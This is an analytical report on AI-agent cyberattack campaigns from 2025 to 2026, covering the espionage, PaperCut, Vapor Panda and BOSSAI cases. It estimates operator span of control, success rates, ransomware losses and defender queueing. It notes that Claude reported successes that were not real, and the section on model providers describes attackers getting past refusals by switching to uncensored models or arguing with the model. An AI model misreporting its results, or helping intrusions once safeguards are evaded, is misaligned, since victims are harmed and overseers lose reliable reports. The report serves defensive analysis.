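An intrusion can also be in progress without keeping an agent busy. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, investigated by the security company Kaspersky. The attackers broke in by hand and installed an agent about two weeks later. Reaching domain administrator accounts took another three to four days, but the bursts of activity Kaspersky describes total only about six hours. At that rate, 50 intrusions in progress would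 need only three or four agents working at any moment.

### How many intrusions one person can supervise

Span of control is the number of intrusions one human operator can keep running at once. If each intrusion takes a share s of the operator's time, the operator can handle at most 1/s intrusions.

In total across Anthropic's two timed examples from the 2025 espionage campaign, a person was busy for about 4% to 5% of the time (7 of 187 minutes, or 30 of 630), which gives a span of 21 to 27 intrusions per person.

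Anthropic estimates that humans account for 10% to 20% of the overall effort. If they are also needed for that share of the time, one operator could run far fewer intrusions at once, only five to ten.

The right number depends on what the extra human work was. Building the software framework is done once, so it delays the start of a campaign but doesn't limit how many intrusions can run afterwards. Choosing a target or checking whether a stolen password works has to be repeated for every intrusion. Claude often reported successes that weren't real, so much of the extra work was probably recurring, and five to ten seems the safer estimate for 2025.

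Even that requires an operator who is always available. The people behind the 2025 campaign worked office hours, while agents can work all night. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, enough to supervise 16 intrusions that need 30 minutes each or 68 that need seven. By Little's law, the average number running over the whole 24 hours would be only seven to nine, even with the shorter human times in Anthropic's examples. Finished stages would also pile up waiting for approval, because the operator would be busy every minute. An attacker can usually wait, but each delay gives the victim more time to notice.

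The October hacker avoided most of this by hardly supervising the agents. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents did the rest. Fifty projects at once would be about twice the most that one person could supervise according to Anthropic's timings, and the hacker did so little work per target that they could presumably have supervised many more.

It isn't clear why the number didn't reach 500. The tokens cost about $230 a day, which seems too little to have been the obstacle. The hacker may have hit limits on the model account or the servers, or may have had no use for more websites.

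Somebody still has to decide what to do with the accesses. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation, discovered in April 2026, that scanned millions of targets and broke in more than 900 times. Its operator used Claude Code and another agent tool to help run it. The break-ins were opportunistic, but the operator then sorted through the results, checked the stolen data and followed up selectively. A campaign like this can produce accesses much faster than its operator can use them, so the rate at which it gains them may be a poor guide to how many victims suffer a serious loss.

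### The PaperCut campaign

The fastest burst of intrusions in any of these cases came from an attack on PaperCut, print-management software whose maker published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. According to GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of decoy systems, a probably Russian-speaking attacker set up an empty workspace four days later and began to study the flaws. The attacker broke into the first real victim, in Australia, in just under four hours and gained domain administrator access there a little over two hours later.

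The full campaign started the next morning. It reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had got into at least 440 PaperCut systems, which belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries and some others that GreyNoise could not name.

Eleven organisations in 26 seconds is a rate of about 1,500 an hour. At that rate, the attacker would have finished all 440 systems in under 20 minutes, but the attacker actually took about 31 hours. From the end of the first hour until late that evening, the average was about 11 an hour. The attacker had spent much of the previous day preparing the target list used in the opening burst, so the burst is weak evidence of the rate that such a campaign can sustain.

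The two companies that studied the campaign describe AI's role differently. GreyNoise describes hundreds of AI agents using OpenAI's Codex tool with a DeepSeek model. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files from the attacker's exposed server, describes an ordinary program that could handle up to 200 targets at once. The paper calls it "deterministic automation", meaning it followed fixed steps with no model deciding what to do. It places the AI a level above this program, where a person or a model had to work out why a run had failed, change the code and choose which targets to retry.

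Blackpoint Cyber's account explains the 26 seconds better. All the victims ran the same flawed software, so an ordinary program could break into one after another without any new thinking. Hundreds of agents may well have launched and managed the runs, but the burst was probably no faster than a skilled criminal could have achieved with a script ten years ago.

The agents contributed more visibly to preparation and upkeep. They helped turn a published advisory into a working campaign in less than a day, and they kept repairing the program when real networks didn't behave like the attacker's test network. One repair let the program complete its work on eight more targets, and it could retry unfinished targets for up to 100 rounds. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because nobody has timed a skilled team doing the same job without AI. A person was also involved throughout. The agents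 asked for permission to continue at one point, and according to their notes, the user had interrupted a long scan. Blackpoint Cyber says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation.

Deep compromises were far rarer than accesses. GreyNoise found domain administrator access at 12 organisations, about 3% of those it identified. The fastest of these cases took five minutes and the slowest 144, so even at the slowest pace, one agent working through victims one at a time could have managed ten a day.

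This is partly because the attacker did not follow up on every victim straight away. GreyNoise attributes the delays of several days it saw before some of the deep compromises to inaction. But many attempts to go further failed. In a list of 291 failures from 1 September, Blackpoint Cyber found 60 cases in which the attacker could already run commands on the server but could not create an administrator account. On some of these servers the attacker lacked permission, and others were not running Windows. Two days later, 367 of the 398 systems still on the attacker's active list were marked as failed or incomplete.

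Whether those 60 cases count as successes depends on the definition. The attacker's own software recorded them as failures, but anyone counting accesses would record them as successes.

### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

Vapor Panda, an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, spread its agents over much more varied targets than the PaperCut victims, which shared a flaw. Beginning on 17 October 2026, it used a single installation of ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers. Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of the organisations, where the group installed a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. The group also tried to guess passwords at at least 12 others.

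CrowdStrike gave a far higher figure in an interview with CyberScoop. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which relays the interview, about 70% of the targets, or 140, were either confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion that CrowdStrike accepted with moderate confidence. Vapor Panda's success rate was therefore between 4.5% and 70%, and it gained access to anywhere from less than one target a day to about 13.

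A 70% success rate would be remarkable for agents starting without stolen data, since the rates were 10% in October's website campaign and about 13% in the 2025 espionage campaign. But for at least one Vapor Panda target, a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's records. If other targets had also lost data in earlier breaches, many more than nine intrusions could plausibly have succeeded. Nine is best treated as a minimum, because CrowdStrike could confirm only what it could see and some intrusions may have gone further after the 11 days.

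It is also uncertain how many intrusions ran at once. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that AI tools had let the group target hundreds of organisations simultaneously. If the group had 200 targets over 11 days, it may have been working on far fewer at any one time. By Little's law, an average of about 18 would have been in progress if work on each target lasted one day, and about 55 if it lasted three. The average would be close to 200 only if work on most targets lasted nearly the whole period.

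CrowdStrike's written report, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, is more cautious. It concludes that the agents' range of methods "likely enables" one operator to cover more targets at once than manual work would allow. The operator still gave instructions at decision points, so this group was still limited by human attention, unlike the October hacker.

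According to Meyers, a person typing commands manages up to 40 an hour, while the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500, nearly 38 times as many. The number of intrusions won't necessarily rise as much, because agents may run dozens of commands to learn something an experienced person would have guessed, and a defender can slow an intrusion in ways that running commands faster won't overcome.

Deep work on one victim can use a lot of computing. In one ARTEX intrusion by Vapor Panda, the planning agents alone used 1.4 billion tokens. If the model read 200,000 tokens at each step, that would be 7,000 steps. Using that many tokens on each of 200 targets would cost $56,000 even at Fable's price for stored text, or 11 times the token bill for the whole October campaign.

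A state could easily pay this, and the group used DeepSeek, which is cheaper, for most of the work. Korea JoongAng Daily suggests that the group may have run models on its own computers. If so, the number of machines, rather than the token price, would limit how many deep intrusions could run at once. The figure of 1.4 billion tokens may also be unusually high, since CrowdStrike reported it for a single intrusion and gave no average.

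Microsoft found that a different Chinese-linked group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX to go from initial targeting to privileged cloud access in under three hours in several cases, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Together with the PaperCut timings, this suggests that deep compromises are scarce because most attempts fail or attackers don't try, not because successful ones take long.

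### A campaign in which the agents got nowhere

In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking attacker gave a DeepSeek agent a task and let it choose its own targets. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, could reconstruct what happened because the agent accidentally put the attacker's files on the open internet.

The agent began with a tool for building AI applications and found 84 copies of it online. It identified one running a vulnerable version, but the attack needed settings that this copy didn't have. The agent judged the product a poor target, compared ten families of software and switched to a popular program for automating office tasks. There were 25,209 copies in China. It sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attacks on these three also failed because the pages the agent needed required a login. It then scanned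 more than 50 other systems and found none it could use.

The same attacker had more success working manually with conventional tools, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers for a data-analysis program. Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets, but this total combines the agent's work with the manual work, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for either.

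How badly the agent did depends on what counts as an attempt. It found only four systems with vulnerable versions. If only those count, and each attack had a 10% chance of success, as in the October campaign, all four would fail about two thirds of the time. If each of the 84 copies and the 50-odd systems in the last scan counts as an attempt, 130 or more failures at the same success rate would happen less than once in a million times.

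That second calculation wrongly treats the failures as independent. Every copy of a program needed the same unusual settings for the attack to work, so one missing condition could make it fail on all of them. In the PaperCut campaign, by contrast, one flaw worked on hundreds of systems. Agents of similar ability can therefore gain either no accesses or several hundred in a campaign against a single product.

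Unit 42 considers the margin of failure narrow because the attacks would have worked on systems with weaker settings. That is fair, but systems with those settings may be rare, and the agent's search found none. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. This seems generous, because the search checked the versions of about 40 servers, which a short script could also do quickly. Choosing which software to attack next is a better example of work that used to need a person.

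### Attempts, accesses and deep compromises compared

The table lists these campaigns alongside the earlier ones. For the retailers' case, Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* repeats a figure of up to 100 companies in five days. That figure almost certainly counts attempts rather than victims, because it is close to the 105 attacks in Gambit's logs over six days.

| Campaign | Period counted | Attempts | Accesses | Deep compromises |
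|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Up to 3½ weeks | About 30 | About 4 | Not reported |
| Mass scanning, found April 2026 | Not reported | Millions scanned | More than 900 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek agent, May 2026 | One session | 4 vulnerable systems, more than 130 examined | 0 | 0 |
| Same attacker, by hand | Not reported | Not reported separately | 3 organisations and 11 servers | Not reported |
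| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | 31 hours for the main campaign | At least 517 | 440 systems | 12 |
| Online retailers, September 2026 | 6 days | 105 | 27 | Not reported |
| Company websites, September–October 2026 | 22 days | 1,139 | A little over 100 | Not reported |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | 11 days | More than 200 | 9 confirmed, about 140 suspected | At least 1 |

Vapor Panda's one known deep compromise was at a pharmaceutical company, where the agents worked their way up to an account that controlled the whole enterprise. The other confirmed victims had backdoors in their networks, but it isn't clear how much of those networks the group controlled.

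Success rates from different rows aren't comparable, because investigators start counting attempts at different points. The PaperCut success rate of 85% is 440 accesses out of the 517 systems in the first full run, after the attacker had already removed many unpromising ones. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker's broadest list held 4,107 addresses, and 440 accesses would be about 11% of that list. The mass-scanning operation got into fewer than one target in a thousand, because its millions of scans include systems that never had the flaw.

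The cases are also a skewed sample. Researchers got such detailed counts because the attackers behind the PaperCut, DeepSeek, mass-scanning and company-website campaigns all left servers or control panels open to the internet. More careful attackers probably run fewer intrusions at once, since heavy traffic attracts attention, but some may run more and hide it better.

Total attack volume also depends on how many people run such campaigns. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and had already seen 126 in October when it spoke to CyberScoop. Part of that increase may come from analysts learning what to look for. But copies of ARTEX kept circulating after its developer withdrew the code in October, iTnews reports, so new operators can add to the total even if nobody learns to supervise more intrusions at once.

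## From access to damage

The number of intrusions is a poor guide to losses, because an attacker who gets in still has to use the access to do damage. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker entered at least 440 systems but got deep into only 12 organisations. If each of the 440 intrusions had cost $85,000, the average in the ransomware example from Murray and colleagues, the total would be about $37 million. If only the 12 deep compromises had led to losses, at $0.8 million each, the total would be just under $10 million. If the attacker did nothing further, the victims lost little beyond the cost of cleaning up.

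### What becomes of an access

Attackers leave much of their access unused. Check Point Research (2026) describes a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen that held about 14,700 compromised devices and 969 working logins but named only 38 victims in its first weeks. That is about one named victim per 390 devices, although one organisation may own several devices and the gang may not have named victims who paid quickly. Unused access costs an organisation nothing until someone discovers it, but the organisation then has to pay for an investigation to find out whether anything happened.

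Some attackers sell their access to other criminals. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reports an average price of $439 in early 2026, down from $1,427 three years earlier. The prices come from the security firm Darkweb IQ, which attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access, partly from AI-assisted tools. At $439 each, access to the October hacker's hundred or so websites would have sold for about $44,000, almost nine times the token bill. But access to a website may be worth much less than access to a company's internal network.

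The sale of access to a victim's systems can be an early sign of a ransomware attack, though the sale does no damage by itself. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and the number of named US victims both rose above normal in the 30 days after access brokers had unusually high income.

Attackers may also copy data, demand money or disrupt the victim's work, any of which can be expensive for the victim even if the attacker earns nothing. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom and still lost more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B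 in 2023*.

A single intrusion can also harm many organisations. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) describes an attack in which hackers, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, took data belonging to about 200 customers of an online software provider in roughly 34 hours. The number of victims is higher than the number of intrusions in this case, but far lower than the number of devices in The Gentlemen's case.

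### The bottleneck after the break-in

More intrusions need not lead to many more losses if access is plentiful but ways to profit from it are scarce. Herley makes this argument about stolen bank passwords in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a money mule, who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers begin to bounce. Herley cites his 2012 work with Florêncio, in which they identified mule recruitment as the limiting factor in password theft.

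Suppose a thief has 10,000 bank passwords and 50 money mules who can each make two transfers. The thief can empty at most 100 accounts, and stealing another 90,000 passwords wouldn't raise that limit. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* counts a stolen password as a failure for the attacker if no irreversible transfer follows.

The money in ransomware fits this argument. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access brokers in 2025 and about $820 million to ransom payments. Some ransomware attacks don't start with a broker, and some brokers don't sell to ransomware gangs, but a ratio of almost 60 to 1 suggests that most of the value comes from what happens after the break-in.

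Mules matter much less for ransomware, because the victim sends the money, usually in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. Criminals can also hire others to launder it. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, about 20 times the year's ransom payments. Much of that capacity serves other crimes, but laundering still seems unlikely to be the main limit on ransomware.

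The scarcer resource now seems to be victims willing to pay. The best evidence comes from Cl0p, which has used the method of its MOVEit thefts against several other products. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, estimates how many victims paid in each campaign in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
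|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | No figure, but very low | Unknown |

The MOVEit thefts affected about 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere thefts a few months earlier, but only two or three times as many paid. Coveware bases these estimates on its own cases, and its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software, so Coveware has an interest in persuading victims that they needn't pay. Even so, the fall in the share of victims who paid, from 25% to almost nothing, is too large to dismiss.

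Coveware's main explanation for the fall is that companies have learned how little they get for paying. They still have to notify regulators, may still face lawsuits, and can't check whether the thieves deleted the data. The volume of attacks may also have contributed. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says that thieves often steal the same customer data more than once in a year, and there is little point in paying one gang to keep data secret if another already has it.

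Attacking many victims can still be profitable. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the ransomware group Akira, which attacked mid-sized companies in record numbers. Akira demanded less than groups that target large enterprises, and an above-average share of its victims paid. Such groups usually lock files as well as steal them, so a victim that pays may at least get its systems back.

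Low payment rates also discourage attackers less when intrusions are cheap. If a successful intrusion costs $50 in tokens and only 2.5% of victims pay, each payment has to cover just $2,000 in tokens, though contacting and pressuring victims would probably cost much more than the tokens.

### Whether models can do the rest

One objection to the bottleneck argument is that language models can also do some of this later work. Suppose agents give a gang 1,000 accesses a month, but its members have time to pursue only 40. One access in 50 belongs to a company that would pay $1 million, and the others would pay nothing. If the gang chooses at random, it will find an average of 0.8 payers a month, and doubling the number of accesses won't change that. If a model can read the stolen files and identify the 20 good prospects, the gang's income rises 25-fold without any more intrusions. Extra accesses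 would then increase its income too, since 2,000 of them would contain 40 good prospects, as many as the gang can handle.

Carlini and colleagues' experiment with the Enron emails showed that a model could do some of this sorting, and criminals have since tried it. In the 2025 extortion case with at least 17 victims, Claude selected which data to steal and wrote demands designed to frighten each victim, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Arete (2026), another company that responds to attacks, reports that in the first half of 2026 criminal groups appeared to be using AI more often to find valuable information in stolen data.

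A model that reads stolen files can make a threat more specific, but it is much less clear that this persuades more victims to pay. A more specific threat doesn't make a criminal's promise to delete the files more believable. When attackers stole data without locking any files, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter, within the usual variation.

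Models may instead help gangs get more from the victims who do pay. The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, and better-informed demands could be part of the reason. But the largest recent payments among Coveware's clients had a different cause. A few of them raised the average to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, when the median was $150,000. Coveware attributes much of that to the Silent Ransom Group, which targeted law firms through phone calls and sometimes sent people to their offices. The group works slowly on a few rich victims, which is almost the opposite of a mass campaign by agents.

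### What the BOSSAI agents took

A 2026 attack on emergency services and universities shows that targeting many organisations may yield few successes. *BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published on 4 November, describes a single operator in Taiwan who aimed 12 AI agents at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents collected data or entered systems at about ten of these organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

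In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets across 45 universities and took data from three of the universities, a success rate of 7% by university but only 0.6% by target. In Mexico, they collected about 206,800 residential phone records, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. They also took data from an account table at a Taiwanese lender.

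The most serious confirmed theft was of emergency dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, including the times and streets of incidents. These were case records, so the agents couldn't use them to follow ambulances in real time. The agents also found a fire department's patient platform that exposed heart readings and ambulance video from 2018. Acronis' summary mentions stolen medical data, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of this platform describes the records only as exposed. That doesn't establish that the operator kept a copy, though the patients' loss of privacy could be serious either way.

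Acronis presumes, without being certain, that the operator hoped to make money. If so, sorting the results was an obstacle. The agents didn't communicate with one another, so the operator had to copy results from one to the next by hand. The agents also sometimes produced more data than one person could handle. The operator had told them to work without asking questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base that they classified as outside their task.

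This is only weak evidence against the claim that models can remove the bottleneck. Commercial models mostly refused to attack anything, which left the operator with less capable ones that made many mistakes. The agents that took data from 200 customers of a software provider used Claude and seem to have handled large amounts of data much better. But according to The Tribune's summary of Anthropic's findings, people still largely chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

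Acronis doesn't estimate the damage, and no source found so far gives a total for any campaign run by parallel agents. NDTV mentions a report on each of the 19 organisations that the 44-agent operation checked for weaknesses, but it doesn't mention any losses. The damage could still have been large, but any claim that such campaigns have already caused billions of dollars in losses would be a guess.

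### Ransomware attacks and payments since 2023

Ransomware data is the closest substitute, because several companies count attacks and Chainalysis traces the payments, but none of the counts separates attacks by AI agents from the rest.

| Year | Ransom payments | Claimed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 4,400 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 4,634 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 50% more than in 2024 |
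| 2026 | No annual total yet | 6,256 in the first half, 2,627 in the third quarter |

The 2023 payment total and the attack counts for 2023 and 2024 are from Freed (2025), in *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024*. The other payment totals are from Chainalysis, which takes the 50% increase from the tracking service eCrime.ch. The count for the first half of 2026 is from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), and the third-quarter count is from the research firm Comparitech, as reported by Coker (2026) in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*. Flashpoint and Comparitech count differently, so the apparent drop after June doesn't show that attacks declined. By Comparitech's count, the third quarter was a record, up 61% on a year earlier.

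Chainalysis's payment totals tend to rise as it identifies more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Payments in 2025 were therefore roughly level with 2024 and well below 2023. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports a similar estimate from TRM Labs of about $850 million in 2025, little changed from the year before, while the number of victims named on gangs' websites rose by more than 40%.

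On Chainalysis's current figures, payments per claimed victim fell by 39% in 2025. If total payments eventually reach $900 million, the fall would be 33%. Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, says in the Chainalysis report that gangs have shifted towards small and medium-sized firms because they believe these firms pay faster. He says the gangs seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

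Part of the divergence may come from how people count attacks. Gangs publish victims' names mainly to pressure those who haven't paid, so the lists can grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rate for 2024 as 63.8%, and Chainalysis puts the 2025 rate at 28%. The share who refused would then have doubled, from 36% to 72%. If gangs named everyone who refused and nobody else, the same number of attacks would have produced twice as many names, more than enough to explain a 50% rise. Real lists don't match refusals that exactly, and the payment rates are uncertain, but attacks may have risen by much less than 50%.

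Gangs also exaggerate their victim counts. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from rivals. Of the 2,627 attacks that gangs claimed in the third quarter of 2026, victims had confirmed only 247 when Comparitech published its count. The others may still be real, since many victims keep quiet. Not all real attacks are serious, however. Google Cloud notes that the gang with the busiest site around the start of 2025 often did little more than break into websites and steal data.

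Falling ransom payments leave criminals with less money to spend on further attacks, but they don't show that victims are losing less. In the example from Murray and colleagues, the ransom is about a fifth of the average loss. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage. That is about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

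Refusing to pay can also leave other people worse off in the short run. Coker reports that the state of Berlin refused to pay a gang $2.3 million, and the gang then published 5.7 terabytes of stolen data, including citizens' personal information. Coveware expects some gangs to respond to falling payments by going back to locking files, which puts more pressure on victims. That would make each intrusion more disruptive. This shift hadn't happened among Coveware's clients by mid-2026, when fewer cases than before involved locked files or disrupted services.

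### Who bears the losses

If cheap intrusions make smaller organisations worth attacking, total dollar losses may understate the harm to them. A $200,000 loss is 10% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million, while a $20 million loss is only 0.2% for a company that takes in $10 billion. The larger loss adds a hundred times as much to the total, although the smaller one is more likely to put a firm out of business.

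Surnow argues that the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks may fall on small and foreign firms because they have fewer ways to protect themselves. Anthropic at first gave only about fifty critical-infrastructure organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It later expanded access to about 200 organisations, still mostly multinational companies. Small firms may also be unable to afford the tokens or staff to use such a model. Surnow bases this forecast about losses on unequal access to defences and doesn't measure losses by size of firm.

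In the second quarter of 2026, companies with 11 to 100 employees made up 18% of Coveware's cases, and those with more than 10,000 made up 19%, up from the previous quarter. These figures don't show that small firms are the main victims. Since there are far more small companies than large ones, any given large company was much more likely to appear among the cases. The smallest victims may be missing because they can't afford a specialist firm like Coveware. But Coveware considers the number of employees a weak predictor of extortion risk, and puts more weight on how sensitive a company's data is and how well it can recover.

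Some of the loss falls on organisations and people whose systems the attacker never broke into. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data after an attack in June 2026. According to Coker, the gang later began adding MIP's clients to its website to demand money from them. Customers of the software company Klue faced a similar threat. Somebody reportedly paid to have their sales records deleted, but a different criminal group had kept samples and the customers' names. Neither payment ended the threat to the customers, who had no control over the systems the data came from.

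## How defenders limit attack volume

Expected harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. Halving any of these factors halves the total, so defenders can substantially reduce harm without stopping every attempt.

### Patching and hardening

Patching, or installing a software maker's fix for a flaw, lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. It works best against attacks that depend on one shared flaw. PaperCut's customers had about five days between the company's security advisory and the main attack campaign, and those who secured their servers in that time faced little risk from it.

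Attackers are leaving defenders less time to patch flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, by Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines in June, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The agency now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and with machines exposed to the internet.

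Hardening is the broader work of removing weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and accounts with more rights than they need. It can lower both the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm each successful attack does. Irregular recommends building systems so that a first foothold doesn't give full access. On some PaperCut servers, the attacker got in but lacked the permissions to go further.

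Neither measure is quick to apply across thousands of small companies, many of which have nobody whose job it is to do this work.

### Repetition, warnings and mistakes

An attacker who uses the same method on hundreds of organisations gives defenders hundreds of chances to notice it. If each victim notices and reports the intrusion with probability d, the chance that at least one of n victims does so is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 2%, that chance is 18% after ten victims and 87% after a hundred. Once a victim reports the intrusion, security companies can update their products to recognise the method, which makes it less likely to work on organisations the attacker hasn't reached yet.

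Real attacks can be very repetitive. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded about 99,000 requests aimed at stealing passwords and access keys in October 2026, up from 17,000 in July. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that 68,000 of the October requests used a single flaw in Next.js, a tool for building websites. One detection rule could therefore flag more than two thirds of that month's requests. Agents that change their method for each victim would be harder to catch this way.

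Warnings also have to arrive in time. In the example with d at 2%, the first report comes from the 50th victim on average. If a warning then takes 12 hours to reach the remaining targets, and the attacker enters 11 organisations an hour, as in much of the PaperCut campaign's first day, another 132 organisations become victims. Doubling each victim's chance of noticing would spare about 25 organisations, but halving the delay would spare 66.

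Some campaigns finish too quickly for a warning to help much. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* describes a criminal whose agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. Occasionally, though, defenders can act before an attack begins. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown flaw widely, with an exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google found it early and thinks this may have prevented the attack. A warning can also lower the harm per success by giving an organisation that has already been breached a chance to remove the attacker before they steal anything.

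Many warnings in 2026 were possible only because attackers had mistakenly left servers or control panels open to the internet. When defenders use these mistakes to cut a campaign short, they reduce the number of attempts per attacker. But defenders can't rely on such mistakes, because experienced attackers will probably learn to hide their servers, although agents also bring in beginners who may not know what they have left exposed.

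### What model providers can do

Model providers can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, which reduces the number of attackers and how many attempts each one makes. They can also see an attacker's work against many victims at once, which no single victim can.

Cisco Talos, the threat research unit of the networking company Cisco, studied logs left by attackers' AI tools and found that safeguards gave little protection. One attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. In another case, a model began refusing only after it had built the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. The refusals still hindered that attacker, who seemed to know little about programming and had to keep arguing with the model to get faults repaired.

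The logs may make safeguards look weaker than they are, because people who give up after the first refusal leave little for researchers to find. Refusals also hampered the operator behind the BOSSAI attacks.

How much a provider reduces intrusions by blocking attackers depends on what the attackers do next. Suppose 100 criminals each make 1,000 attempts with a provider's model, and 10% of the attempts succeed, for a total of 10,000 intrusions. The provider then blocks all 100. Thirty give up, and the other 70 make the same number of attempts with an open-weight model. If 6% of those attempts succeed, the total falls to 4,200. If the open-weight model were as good as the provider's, the total would fall only to 7,000, and the whole reduction would come from the 30 who gave up.

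Open-weight models already seem good enough for attacking poorly defended websites, since the October hacker appears to have used one. Refusals and account closures should matter more for harder targets, where attackers gain more from the best models.

Attackers don't need their own computers to run an open-weight model. ITPro reports that a China-linked group attacking US medical facilities ran one on cloud systems it had broken into. A cloud company could still disconnect those machines, but the model's developer could not see the group's requests, so it could not have spotted the campaign the way Anthropic spotted one in 2025.

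When attackers use stolen access, closing the account also cuts off the customer who owns it. Between May and November 2026, VulnCheck recorded 1,756 attempts to steal keys for AI services, most often OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That is far fewer than the 99,000 credential requests in October alone, but one working key may be enough to run a campaign.

### When responders run out of time

Most defences need people at some point, if only to decide whether an alert is real. Irregular expects many organisations to fail at this step first, as they get more alerts than their analysts can handle.

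The delay grows slowly at first and then very quickly. In a simple queueing model, alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. A team deals with them one at a time and can finish μ a day on average, though some take much longer than others. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its investigation is:

Average time = 1/(μ − λ)

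The table applies this to a team that works around the clock and can finish ten investigations a day.

| Alerts per day | Share of capacity | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 4.8 hours |
| 8 | 80% | 12 hours |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

The number of alerts doesn't quite double between the top and bottom rows, but the delay grows fiftyfold. A team with spare time can catch up after a bad day, while a team that is nearly always busy still has a backlog when the next bad day comes. At 12 alerts a day, the queue keeps growing by two alerts a day, and after a month a new alert waits about six days.

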